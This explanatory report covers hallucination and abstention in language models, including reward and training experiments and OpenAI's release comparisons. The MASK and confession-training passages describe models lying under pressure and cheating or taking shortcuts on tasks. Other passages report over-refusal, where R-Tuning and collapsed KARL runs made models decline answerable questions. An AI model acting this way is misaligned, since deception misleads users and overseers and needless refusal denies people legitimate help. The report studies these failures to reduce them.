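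Another way to use extra computation is to sample many answers and take a majority vote. This reduced errors in all five models tested. With 15 samples instead of one, GPT-5 mini's error rate fell by 8 points. On SimpleQA, most of the wrong answers that voting removed became abstentions, and the share ranged from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 97% for Qwen3-8B. This is probably because wrong guesses vary between samples and split the vote, while every "I don't know" counts towards the same outcome.

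Researchers can also use the extra computation to make models abstain. In *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model considers a question from several angles, such as history and fiction, and abstains if the answers conflict. For example, leading models name the fictional Quasimodo when asked who the bell ringer of Notre Dame is, but a model that also considers the real cathedral has reason to abstain.

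### Why reasoning alone runs out

Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the small gains in accuracy. Suppose a question has m equally likely answers and nothing about other facts helps to choose between them, as with a stranger's birthday. Let I be the information that the trained model contains about the right answer. However long the model reasons, and however many samples it draws, its final answer can't contain more information than I. A standard result called Fano's inequality then limits its accuracy:

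Chance of not giving the right answer ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

For a birthday, m is 365. If the model has no information about it, I is zero and the chance of failure is at least 88%. A blind guess actually fails 99.7% of the time, so the limit is loose, but no amount of reasoning can bring the chance of failure below it.

The limit applies only to accuracy, because the formula counts both abstentions and wrong answers as failures. It can't be used to predict whether a model that lacks a fact will abstain or make something up. Reasoning can still help when the model has the fact but can't recall it directly, as when Gemini listed the kings of Nepal in order. GPT-5 mini's gain on SimpleQA shows that this happens, but after a few hundred tokens the models seem to have retrieved most of what reasoning could help them recall.

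Search lifts the limit by giving the model new information. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of obscure, hard-to-find facts, and varied the length of its reasoning with and without a search tool. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the error rate by more than 10 percentage points. With search, longer reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the error rate from 16.6% to 8.0%.

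Under the midpoint split, the accuracy term accounts for 2.7 points of this last fall and the behaviour term for 5.9. But GPT-5 mini didn't become more cautious, since it abstained on 39% of the questions, down from 42%. The conditional hallucination rate fell because right answers replaced wrong ones more often than they replaced abstentions. The behaviour term can therefore improve because a model found better evidence.

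### Training a model to reason

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with the models they were made from. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B came from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B came from Qwen 2.5 32B. Each pair shared the same architecture and pretraining, so the comparison can show how learning to reason changed a model, which switching reasoning on in a finished model does not.

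AbstentionBench draws on 20 datasets and includes more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some have a false premise or concern something nobody knows. Others leave out a necessary detail. For example, a user might ask how much medicine to give a dog without stating its weight, which the dose depends on. A model can pass by asking for the weight or pointing out that it is missing.

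When they should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24% less often on average. This was true even in mathematics, where their training had improved their accuracy on answerable problems. They often made up the missing information and used it to solve the problem. Giving s1.1 more reasoning tokens raised its accuracy, but its rate of appropriate abstention stayed the same on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

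Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version from each stage of post-training. Training on example replies and on preferences between replies generally improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. The final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, made abstention worse. The researchers suspect that rewarding definite, correct answers discourages models from admitting uncertainty.

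The models seem to have noticed some of the problems they failed to report, since they expressed uncertainty more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can represent internally whether a problem is solvable and still fail to abstain.

Part of the failure on these questions, then, is that models don't report what they can detect. In AbstentionBench, instructions on when to abstain helped both kinds of model. Training can also help, though the problem persists. OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

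OpenAI found that its reasoning model o3 made more false statements than its less capable predecessor, o1. On PersonQA without browsing, o1 got 47% of questions right and 16% wrong, while o3 got 59% right and 33% wrong. OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones.

The figures fit that description. Per 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. By the midpoint split, its higher accuracy lowered the error rate by 6.6 points, and its greater readiness to answer raised it by 23.6. The change was smaller on SimpleQA, where accuracy rose from 47% to 49% and errors rose from 44% to 51%.

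OpenAI described what o3 did but not why, and said that finding the cause would take more research. Since o1 and o3 are both reasoning models, reasoning itself can't explain the difference between them. Reinforcement learning that gave no credit for "I don't know" could have made o3 more likely to answer, but so could a change in its training examples, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which did.

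## What changes when only the honesty training changes?

Training experiments can separate the effects of capability gains and honesty training, which a comparison of released models, such as o1 and o3, can't. Researchers start from one model, train several copies on the same questions, and change only how the training treats "I don't know". All the copies start with the same knowledge, so the copy trained without a reason to abstain shows what the others would have done without that reason.

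### When a guess pays

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. On average, an attempt earns

p − (1 − p)c

The expected score from guessing is above zero only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than c/(1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, c is 0, so any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

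To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence t, set c/(1 + c) equal to t and solve for c, which gives c = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 90% therefore needs a penalty of 9 points, and a threshold of 75% needs 3. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but by their own formula that corresponds to 67%.)

Kalai and colleagues base their case against ordinary grading on this arithmetic. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. If two models have the same knowledge, one that always guesses will therefore outscore one that admits uncertainty on nearly all of these tests. They conclude that developers who compete on these tests will keep producing models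 that guess, and that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't outweigh the rest. They want the main benchmarks to adopt penalties of this kind, as some national exams do.

One reply is that developers can penalise errors in training even if a benchmark's grading rule doesn't, and accept slightly lower benchmark scores. The argument therefore depends on how much leaderboards influence developers, which a survey of grading rules can't measure.

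A more serious reply is that a penalty trains a model to withhold wrong answers but doesn't help it identify them. As Yona and colleagues argued, a model with a typical ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones has to give up many right answers to remove most of its errors. Terven and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained Qwen3-14B with penalties for errors and tested it at confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%. Averaged over the two thresholds, the original model, with the threshold stated in its prompt, got about 45% of TriviaQA questions right and 34% wrong. The best of four trained versions got about 22% right and 6% wrong. That is an improvement at such strict thresholds, but the model lost nearly as many right answers as wrong ones. On NQ-Open, all four versions scored below a model that never answers. The best version also adjusted little to the stated threshold,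 and raising it from 65% to 85% reduced the share of TriviaQA questions it answered by only 2 points.

The reply limits what better grading could achieve by itself, but it does not refute the main claim, because rewards do change how often models guess. In an earlier round of experiments, Terven and colleagues compared a reward that penalised errors with one that gave zero for both errors and abstentions. They used three models and two question sets, and scored every model with penalties for errors. The penalising reward produced the better score in all six combinations of model and question set.

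### Changing one number in the reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the reward more sharply in *TruthRL*. They used reinforcement learning to train Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The model wrote several replies to each question, and training made the replies that scored above the group's average more likely.

In the control version, a right answer earned +1 and everything else −1. In the TruthRL version, an abstention earned 0 instead. If a group contains one false answer and one "I don't know", the control reward gives both −1, so the model doesn't learn to prefer either. Under the TruthRL reward, the abstention scores higher and becomes more likely.

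The table shows averages over four question sets, three of which the models had not trained on. The models answered from memory.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama, control reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Llama, TruthRL reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen, no further training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
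| Qwen, control reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, TruthRL reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The fairest comparison is between the two trained versions, since they differ only in the reward for abstaining. For Llama, changing that reward lowered the error rate by 42.8 points and accuracy by 5.7 points. If the control model had withheld the same number of answers at random, its accuracy would have fallen by about 18 points and its error rate by only 31. Llama must therefore have used some knowledge of which answers were doubtful when it abstained.

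The control rows also support Kalai and colleagues' argument. Rewarding only right answers nearly eliminated abstention in both models. Both models learned to give more right answers, but their error rates also rose by 9 to 10 points. Ordinary supervised training, in which the model practises giving the reference answers, was worse still. It raised Llama's error rate to 75.2% and lowered its accuracy to 24.8%. Wei and colleagues think that when a model practises giving answers it doesn't know, it learns to state things it doesn't know.

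They also varied b, the number of points earned for abstaining. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p − (1 − p) is greater than b, so the threshold for p is (1 + b)/2. The next table gives Llama's results on CRAG, this time with retrieved documents.

| Points for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
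| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% reduced error by 7.5 points and accuracy by 1.1 points. Raising it from 50% to 75% reduced error by only 3.6 more points and accuracy by another 6.1. The additional answers the model withheld in this second step were more often right than wrong, as the theory predicts. A developer can always set a stricter threshold to get fewer errors, but the model will then lose more right answers for each error it avoids.

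### Why equal accuracy matters

On Natural Questions, the set of real search queries from which NQ-Open comes, the Llama model answered 43.9% of questions correctly and 49.2% incorrectly from memory before TruthRL training. After training, it answered 43.8% correctly and 30.9% incorrectly. Because accuracy was almost unchanged, the accuracy term of the midpoint split is close to zero, and nearly all of the 18.3-point fall in wrong answers is due to behaviour. We can also call this an improvement without deciding how many right answers an avoided error is worth, which we would have to do if accuracy had clearly fallen.

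Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the untrained and TruthRL versions of Llama knew equally much. The control version got 47.4% right on the same questions, so reinforcement learning on CRAG had enabled the model to answer more of them correctly. TruthRL training could have done the same while also teaching the model to withhold about as many right answers as it had gained. The trained control is therefore the right baseline for what the model could have answered, and comparing with the untrained model understates how many right answers are lost to honesty training.

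Wei and colleagues also tested whether the training had damaged other abilities. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6% and its error rate fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. An older method, R-Tuning, trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions that it failed in repeated attempts. After R-Tuning on factual questions, Llama declined 91.3% of the mathematics problems, most of which it could solve. A lower error rate is therefore weak evidence of improvement if the model also refuses far more often.

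### How a model learns to say nothing

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, repeated the TruthRL method with the same two base models but trained them on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions. The three-valued reward lowered accuracy much more than it had in TruthRL, especially on unfamiliar material. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it lowered accuracy by 16.8 points for Llama and 18.0 for Qwen, compared with the untrained models.

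With 64 questions in each training batch, the training collapsed and Llama quickly came to abstain on everything. To find the cause, Gao and colleagues sorted the groups of replies by content. Most of the groups that could teach the model anything about abstaining held only wrong answers and abstentions. Every such group made abstention more likely, and these groups dominated before the model had learned to give more right answers. Once all the replies in a group were abstentions, they earned the same score and the model stopped learning.

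The reward encouraged this collapse. Before training, Llama got 38.7% of the questions right and 55.3% wrong, a net score of about −17. Not answering scores 0, so a model could gain about 17 points by never answering, without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that answers selectively can do better, and the runs that didn't collapse reached about 23.

KARL sets the reward for a question by whether any reply in the group is right. If at least one is right, the method treats the question as one the model can answer, and errors and abstentions both get −1. If none is right, abstentions get +1 and errors −1. In the first of two training stages, half the data uses a plain reward for right answers, which encourages the model to try. In the second, all the data uses the group-based reward, which turns persistent errors into abstentions.

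Training can also fail in the opposite way. When Gao and colleagues used only the plain reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining altogether. The second stage couldn't bring abstention back because the model no longer produced any abstentions to reward.

The results below are for Llama.

| Training | Natural Questions, right / wrong | BioASQ, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% / 55.3% | 55.8% / 43.9% |
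| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% / 43.7% | 66.0% / 34.0% |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9% / 11.5% | 39.0% / 4.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% / 16.7% | 57.7% / 9.5% |

On Natural Questions, KARL lowered the error rate by 38.6 points and raised accuracy by 4 points compared with the untrained model. Rewarding right answers, with no honesty training, raised accuracy by 17.6 points (second row). Compared with that control, KARL lowered the error rate by 27 points but also lowered accuracy by 13.6 points, so it removed about two errors for each right answer lost. On BioASQ, it removed three errors for each right answer lost.

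Accuracy on BioASQ rose by 10 points under the plain reward, although ordinary search queries could hardly have taught the model much biomedicine. Most of the gain probably came from better recall or from answers in a form that suited the grader. Reinforcement learning can change what a model is able to say even when it adds few facts, so the assumption that knowledge stayed constant needs testing.

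Some of KARL's advantage over the three-valued reward comes from a lower threshold for answering. Suppose the model writes eight replies to a question and seven of them attempt an answer. Under KARL's reward, answering in the eighth beats abstaining when the model's confidence p is greater than (1 − p)⁷, the chance that the other seven are all wrong. The threshold is about 20%, compared with 50% for the three-valued reward. This fits the table, where KARL gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

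The better method can then depend on the scoring. Gao and colleagues rank methods by a reliability score that discourages abstaining too often. By that score, KARL comes first in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set, and the three-valued reward beats it only for Qwen on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test. By net score, KARL still comes first for Llama on all four question sets, but for Qwen on Natural Questions it scores 2.1 and the three-valued reward scores 6.8.

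### Teaching a model to check its own answers

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, used supervised training instead of rewards. Their method, VeriFY, gives the model worked examples of self-checking. Each example has five steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A larger model writes a related question that tests the answer, for example by rephrasing the original or asking about something the answer implies.
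3. The model answers the related question without seeing its first answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the related question and answer in view.
5. A judge decides whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer, and otherwise with an abstention.

The examples contain many false answers, and a model trained on them in full might learn to repeat the falsehoods. Altinisik and colleagues therefore kept the false steps as context but did not train the model to reproduce them. In one version, they trained it to reproduce only what came after the last false step.

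The researchers trained eight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, on questions from TriviaQA. Their main control was knowledge probing, which trains a model to abstain on the questions it got wrong. The table shows how four of the models did on TriviaQA questions kept out of training. Its VeriFY results are for the version just described.

| Model | Untrained, right / wrong | Knowledge probing | VeriFY |
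|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.1% / 42.8% | 41.1% / 8.1% | 51.7% / 10.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0% / 22.0% | 64.3% / 6.9% | 74.7% / 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% / 32.2% | 52.9% / 7.9% | 61.1% / 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9% / 14.8% | 70.2% / 9.5% | 75.8% / 9.7% |

The comparison is easy for Llama because the two methods left it with almost the same error rate. With VeriFY, it kept 5.6 more right answers per 100 questions. The other three models also kept more right answers with VeriFY, but they made a few more errors.

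Comparing results with about equal accuracy shows what individual parts of the method contributed. Gemma-3-12B answered 70.8% of questions correctly and 10.1% incorrectly when trained on the whole examples. Excluding the false steps from training lowered the error rate to 7.2% and left accuracy almost unchanged at 70.9%. With Gemma-3-4B, another version of VeriFY matched the accuracy of a method that samples the untrained model repeatedly and withholds unstable answers, but it made errors on 14.1% of questions, compared with 22.5% for the sampling method.

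To check whether the models had lost knowledge, Altinisik and colleagues gave them MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A model has to choose an option, so its score doesn't fall just because it is more cautious. The largest drop was about 1.6 points, for Llama-3.1-8B, and one Qwen model improved slightly. Losses this small can't account for much of the change on TriviaQA, although MMLU covers different facts and tests recognition rather than recall.

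The caution carried over unevenly to other question sets. On Natural Questions, one version of VeriFY lowered Gemma-3-4B's error rate from 63.5% to 23.1% and its accuracy from 36.3% to 26.4%, removing about four errors for each right answer lost. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the same version lowered Llama-3.1-8B's error rate by 2.2 points and its accuracy by 1.8, which is hardly better than withholding answers at random.

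The examples also had to suit the model's own knowledge. When Altinisik and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on examples written by Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma abstained on only about 1.5% of questions. They suggest that different model families represent uncertainty differently. A simpler reason might be that the two models have learned different facts, so an example in which Qwen expresses uncertainty may concern a question that Gemma can answer.

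VeriFY may improve capability as well as honesty, because the trained model writes out checks before it answers, and this extra reasoning may help it tell which answers are doubtful. To separate the two effects, researchers could have the model carry out the same checks before VeriFY training and measure how well they predict its errors.

### Training without showing any answers

CASAL, a method developed by Yang and colleagues at Meta, offers the strongest reason to think that knowledge didn't increase. The researchers sorted questions by whether the model could reliably answer them, then recorded its activity at one layer as it finished reading each question. They averaged the activity separately for known and unknown questions and took the difference between the two averages. They then shifted the activity for each unknown question further in the "unknown" direction, and the activity for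 each known question in the opposite direction. Then they trained part of that layer to produce the shifted activity by itself.

CASAL's training target contains no answers, so the model can't learn any from it. With 640 examples, CASAL reduced guessing at least as much as standard training methods did with 12,800.

Yang and colleagues measure q, the share of unknown questions that the model attempts. The next figures come from tests on questions from different groups or sources than the training questions.

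| | PopQA, before → after | TriviaQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown questions attempted (q) | 74.4% → 23.4% | 50.7% → 32.4% |
| Known questions declined (r) | 18.2% → 19.1% | 7.9% → 11.7% |
| Accuracy on known questions | 91.1% → 84.3% | 95.8% → 90.1% |

Most of the change is in q, which is what honesty training should affect. Scores on MMLU stayed at 68.0%, and those on GSM8K fell by only half a point. Three standard training methods that used the same sorting of questions lowered q on PopQA to between 24.0% and 24.9%. The training method evidently mattered less than having labels that matched the model's knowledge.

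The last row is less reassuring. The PopQA accuracy figure presumably covers only the questions attempted, since the shares declined and answered correctly add up to more than 100%. If so, the model's errors on known questions rose from about 7% to 13%. Shifting its internal activity seems to have disturbed some answers that it used to get right. The MMLU score didn't reflect this, which is a reason not to rely on one general test to show that a model can still recall what it knew.

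CASAL also worked on a model that answers questions about pictures. After the training, the model tried to answer 33.3% of the unknown questions in a set about dishes from around the world, down from 72.4%.

### Training against lies

Abstention training addresses guessing, but a model that lies already has a consistent answer, so remedies for lying have to change whether it states that answer under pressure. Ren and colleagues used MASK, their test for lying, to evaluate two such remedies on Meta's older Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B models.

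The first was an instruction, placed before each scenario, to respond honestly and truthfully. It raised the honesty score by 12.2% for the smaller model and 8.8% for the larger one. An instruction doesn't change a model's parameters, so this gain can't come from new knowledge.

The second was representation engineering, which works much like CASAL. Ren and colleagues gave a model the same inputs with instructions to be honest or dishonest, and recorded how its internal activity differed. They then trained small added components to shift the model's activity in the honest direction. The honesty score rose by 6.6% for the smaller model and 13.1% for the larger.

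The models still told many lies under either remedy. The gains may also overstate how often the models told the truth, because MASK counts an evasive reply as not lying, just as it does a truthful one.

Ren and colleagues also investigated why some models lie more than others. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, including honest acts such as returning a lost wallet and dishonest ones such as falsifying a financial report. Models whose choices put a higher value on honesty lied less often on MASK. This is only a correlation, but it fits the view that lying depends on what a model's training has taught it to favour, and it suggests a target for further training.

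Another approach, confession training, teaches models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents the method as an early proof of concept. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-5 by reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks. In a quarter of cases, the model also had to report afterwards whether it had complied with OpenAI's safety policy.

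The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty. A model that cheated keeps any reward it earned on the task and can earn more by admitting that it cheated. Four OpenAI researchers, whom Willison (2026) quotes, compare this to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can turn itself in. They expect the confession reward to be harder to exploit than the task reward, because the model doesn't have to lie in its confession to keep the task reward.

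Confession training could make a model more honest without reducing its error rate. If the model invents a source in its answer and admits this in a second output, a grader who sees only the answer will still count an error. The admission helps whoever reads the second output, but it depends on the model recognizing that something was wrong. A model that wrongly names Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal will not admit the error if it treats that claim as true.

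### From small models to frontier models

The TruthRL, KARL and VeriFY results come from models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. VeriFY tested enough models to look for a trend with model size.

| Family | Smaller model | Share of errors removed | Larger model | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 52% | 9B | 55% |
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 76% | 12B | 69% |
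| Qwen2.5 | 3B | 53% | 7B | 67% |
| Llama 3 | 3B | 41% | 8B | 34% |

VeriFY removed a larger share of errors from the bigger model in two families and a smaller share in the other two. Model size doesn't seem to matter much within this narrow range, but a frontier model may be hundreds of times larger.

A model's earlier training probably matters more. Before VeriFY, the Gemma models abstained on less than 1% of TriviaQA questions, while the smaller Llama abstained on 15% and the larger on 5%. The Llama models also gained least. The developers of Llama 3 introduced knowledge probing, so these models may already have had some of the benefit. Frontier models have usually had extensive post-training, so adding one more round of abstention training to a finished model might achieve little, even if the earlier rounds had achieved a lot. To measure the effect of those earlier rounds, a developer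 would have to train a second copy of the model with abstention training left out of the original process.

The tasks also differ, since these experiments mostly used short factual questions with one right answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of reply work poorly for long answers, which can mix true and false claims. Yang and colleagues have not yet tested CASAL systematically on reasoning models.

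OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compares the model before and after post-training. Post-training raised GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model rejects popular misconceptions, but it worsened calibration, making the model's confidence a poorer guide to whether it was right. Both versions had the same pretraining. However, the comparison treats post-training as a single step, so it can't show whether honesty training caused the improvement on TruthfulQA.

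The confession work on GPT-5 isolates one kind of honesty training in a much more capable model, but it trains the report that follows an answer, not the answer itself. Neither result provides a frontier equivalent of the TruthRL table, which compares two copies of one model that differ only in the reward for abstaining. Such a comparison needs two training runs. These take little compute for a small model, and each of the VeriFY runs took about 12 hours on four graphics processors. For a frontier model, a developer would need to repeat at least the later part of post-training to produce a second model that guesses more and that it would not want to release.

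## What can a comparison of successive model releases show?

Most public evidence about false statements from leading models comes from their developers, who test each new model against the one it replaces. These tests can show whether the new model makes fewer errors, but they show much less about why, because developers change many things between releases and sometimes change the test as well.

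### What OpenAI reports

In May 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, with GPT-5.5 Instant. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the new model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on prompts in high-stakes areas such as medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

Three months later, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.6 Sol for paying subscribers and GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, for free users. On financial, medical and legal prompts, responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with Sol and 62% less common with Luna, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

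GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on user-flagged conversations. The Next Web (2026) put Astra's hallucination rate at 4.2%, down about two thirds from 12.2%.

OpenAI changed a good deal else each time, and it named a specific cause for the fall in errors only once.

| New model | Compared with | Other changes | Cause OpenAI gives |
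|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | When the model searches, skill at mathematics and images, style of answers, use of past chats and files | None specific |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | More focused answers, readiness to correct the user, a slider for reasoning effort | Better use of the sources it finds |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Pretraining data, grading during reinforcement learning, training on OpenAI's behaviour guidelines | None specific |

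OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes three sets of test prompts. One resembles ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, another consists of the user-flagged conversations, and the third contains difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. A grading model with web access checks each response for false claims. OpenAI reports the share of claims that are false and the share of responses that contain at least one false claim. It chose prompts on which models are especially likely to hallucinate, and warns that the results don't show how often ChatGPT errs in ordinary use.

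The headline percentages are relative, so a 52.5% fall could take the rate from 40% to 19% or from 4% to 1.9%. Like the claim-level rates for o3 and gpt-5-thinking, they can't be separated into the effects of accuracy and behaviour.

### Many changes in one release

If a developer adds training text, improves search and rewards abstention in the same release, the fall in errors is the joint effect of all three changes. Comparing that release with the previous one can't show how much each change contributed, however accurately the developer measures the fall.

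OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 Instant includes an example in which greater capability fairly clearly explains the improvement. A user asks the model to check their work on the equation √(x + 7) = x − 1, where an algebra mistake has led them to x = 3. GPT-5.3 Instant finds that 3 doesn't satisfy the equation, but wrongly concludes that there is no real solution. GPT-5.5 Instant also finds this, but then identifies the mistake and reaches the correct solution, (3 + √33)/2.

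Better mathematical reasoning, rather than greater caution, removed that false conclusion, since both models began by telling the user that the incorrect work was correct. But OpenAI picked this example to show an improvement, and one example is not enough to establish what produced most of the 52.5% fall.

The same release changed how the model decides when to search the web, which could by itself produce a large fall in the error rate. Suppose two models each make errors in 10% of answers from memory and 4% of answers after a search. The older model searches for 20% of prompts and the newer one for 80%. Their error rates are then 8.8% and 5.2%, a fall of 41%, even though the newer model is no more accurate from memory, no better at searching and no more likely to answer "I don't know". With search switched off, both models would make errors in 10% of answers, which would show that the fall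 came from more frequent searching.

OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's reduction in errors to better use of the sources the model finds, especially when an answer depends on dates, numbers or rules. That is a capability gain as this report defines it. The explanation is plausible, given how much search reduced o3's errors, but OpenAI offers it as a description of the design and doesn't report testing the model without this improvement to see how many errors return.

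Default reasoning effort can have a similar effect. GPT-5.5 Instant runs at low effort in ChatGPT, while subscribers can choose how much effort GPT-5.6 Sol puts into each answer. A comparison at each model's usual setting therefore measures the setting as well as the model, and experiments by Zhao and colleagues showed that longer reasoning can raise or lower error rates. OpenAI found that Astra's factual gains over Sol were especially large at very low reasoning settings, so longer reasoning is unlikely to be the main source of those gains. It still could be, because two models can write different amounts of reasoning at settings with the same name.

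The two August models allow a slightly better comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for their release, gives results for both on all three sets of prompts. The falls are relative to GPT-5.5 Instant.

| Prompts | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, legal and financial | Over 60% | Roughly 60% |
| Typical fact-heavy conversations | Roughly 30% | Roughly 60% |
| User-flagged conversations | Roughly 30% | Roughly 60% |

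OpenAI describes Luna as smaller than GPT-5.5 Instant, yet it made fewer errors on every set. More parameters can't explain that, though better training data or better search could. Luna improved about as much as Sol on high-stakes prompts but only about half as much elsewhere. Training aimed at medicine, law and finance could explain this pattern, as could more frequent searching on those subjects.

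Later releases have not separated the effects of capability gains and honesty training. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT‑6 Sol and Luna* that it trained these models with methods similar to Astra's, which brought them Astra's advances in factuality, coding, computer use and alignment. If all of these improve again, that will confirm that the methods work together, but it won't show which of them reduces false statements.

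### Counting claims and counting responses

The size of an improvement can depend heavily on whether the developer counts false claims or responses that contain at least one. When OpenAI compared its reasoning model GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on user-flagged conversations, it found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims in each response.

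A simple model shows how this works. If a response contains n claims and each has a chance e of being false, independently of the others, then

Chance of at least one false claim = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Suppose the older model makes 20 claims per response and 5% of its claims are false. About 64% of its responses then contain an error. If the newer model's claims are false 23% less often, its claim error rate is 3.85%. If it still made 20 claims per response, about 54% of its responses would contain an error. If it made 25, just under 63% would, a drop close to the small one that OpenAI measured, and the average response would contain 0.96 false claims instead of 1.

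Both ways of counting are valid. The error rate per claim helps a reader judge how far to trust a particular sentence, but someone who will act on a whole response, such as a plan for taking several medicines, has more reason to care whether it contains any error.

Shorter answers have the opposite effect. In the same model, cutting a response from 20 claims to 10 reduces the share of responses with an error from 64% to 40%, although each claim is as likely to be false as before. This matters for the August figures because OpenAI had also made GPT-5.6 Sol's answers more focused, and its headline result counted responses rather than claims.

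Shorter responses probably account for only a small part of that result. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, the average response shrank by 21%, from 1,922 characters with GPT-5.5 Instant to 1,514 with Sol. If the number of claims fell in proportion, from 20 to 16, the share of responses with an error would fall by about 13%. For length alone to produce a 68% fall, the number of claims would have to drop from 20 to fewer than five. On HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' questions, Sol's answers were slightly longer than its predecessor's. These calculations are rough because the high-stakes prompts are a different set from HealthBench's and false claims tend to cluster in the same responses.

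OpenAI's May and August figures also can't be combined, because the May figure is based on claims and the August figure on responses. A 52.5% fall followed by a 68% fall would be a total reduction of 85% since GPT-5.3 Instant only if both figures used the same measure. A model could have improved by 85% on one measure and much less on the other.

### Prompts that an older model failed

A test made from an older model's failures tends to favour the newer model, even if the two are equally reliable. Suppose each model gives a wrong answer half the time on 10 of 100 prompts and is always right on the rest, and five of those 10 prompts are the same for both models. If the test consists of the prompts the older model got wrong in one run, then on a second run the older model will get about half of them wrong, and the newer model about a quarter.

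| Prompts | Older model's error rate | Newer model's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 that both find difficult | 50% | 50% |
| 5 that only the older model finds difficult | 50% | 0% |
| 5 that only the newer model finds difficult | 0% | 50% |
| 85 others | 0% | 0% |
| All 100 | 5% | 5% |

A developer who tests both models on the older model's 10 difficult prompts will find an error rate of 50% for the older model and 25% for the newer one. Both models err on 5% of all prompts, but errors appear to have halved because the test leaves out the newer model's difficult prompts. If the developer had used those 10 prompts instead, the older model would have appeared twice as good.

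The bias grows if the developer doesn't rerun the older model. Suppose the developer asks the older model every prompt once and keeps those it gets wrong, about five on average. Its error rate on the recorded answers is 100% by construction, but it would get about half of these prompts right by luck if asked again. The newer model would err on about a quarter. Comparing its new answers with the older model's recorded ones would therefore show a 75% fall in errors where there had been no improvement.

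OpenAI built its user-flagged set from de-identified conversations in which users of "prior models" had reported factual errors. It evidently reran the older models, because it says its comparison values come from the latest versions of those models. Rerunning them removes the larger bias but not the smaller one, whose size depends on which models made the original errors. If most of the errors came from models older than both of those being compared, the bias would depend on how many of those earlier models' weaknesses each had inherited. The older of the two has probably inherited more.

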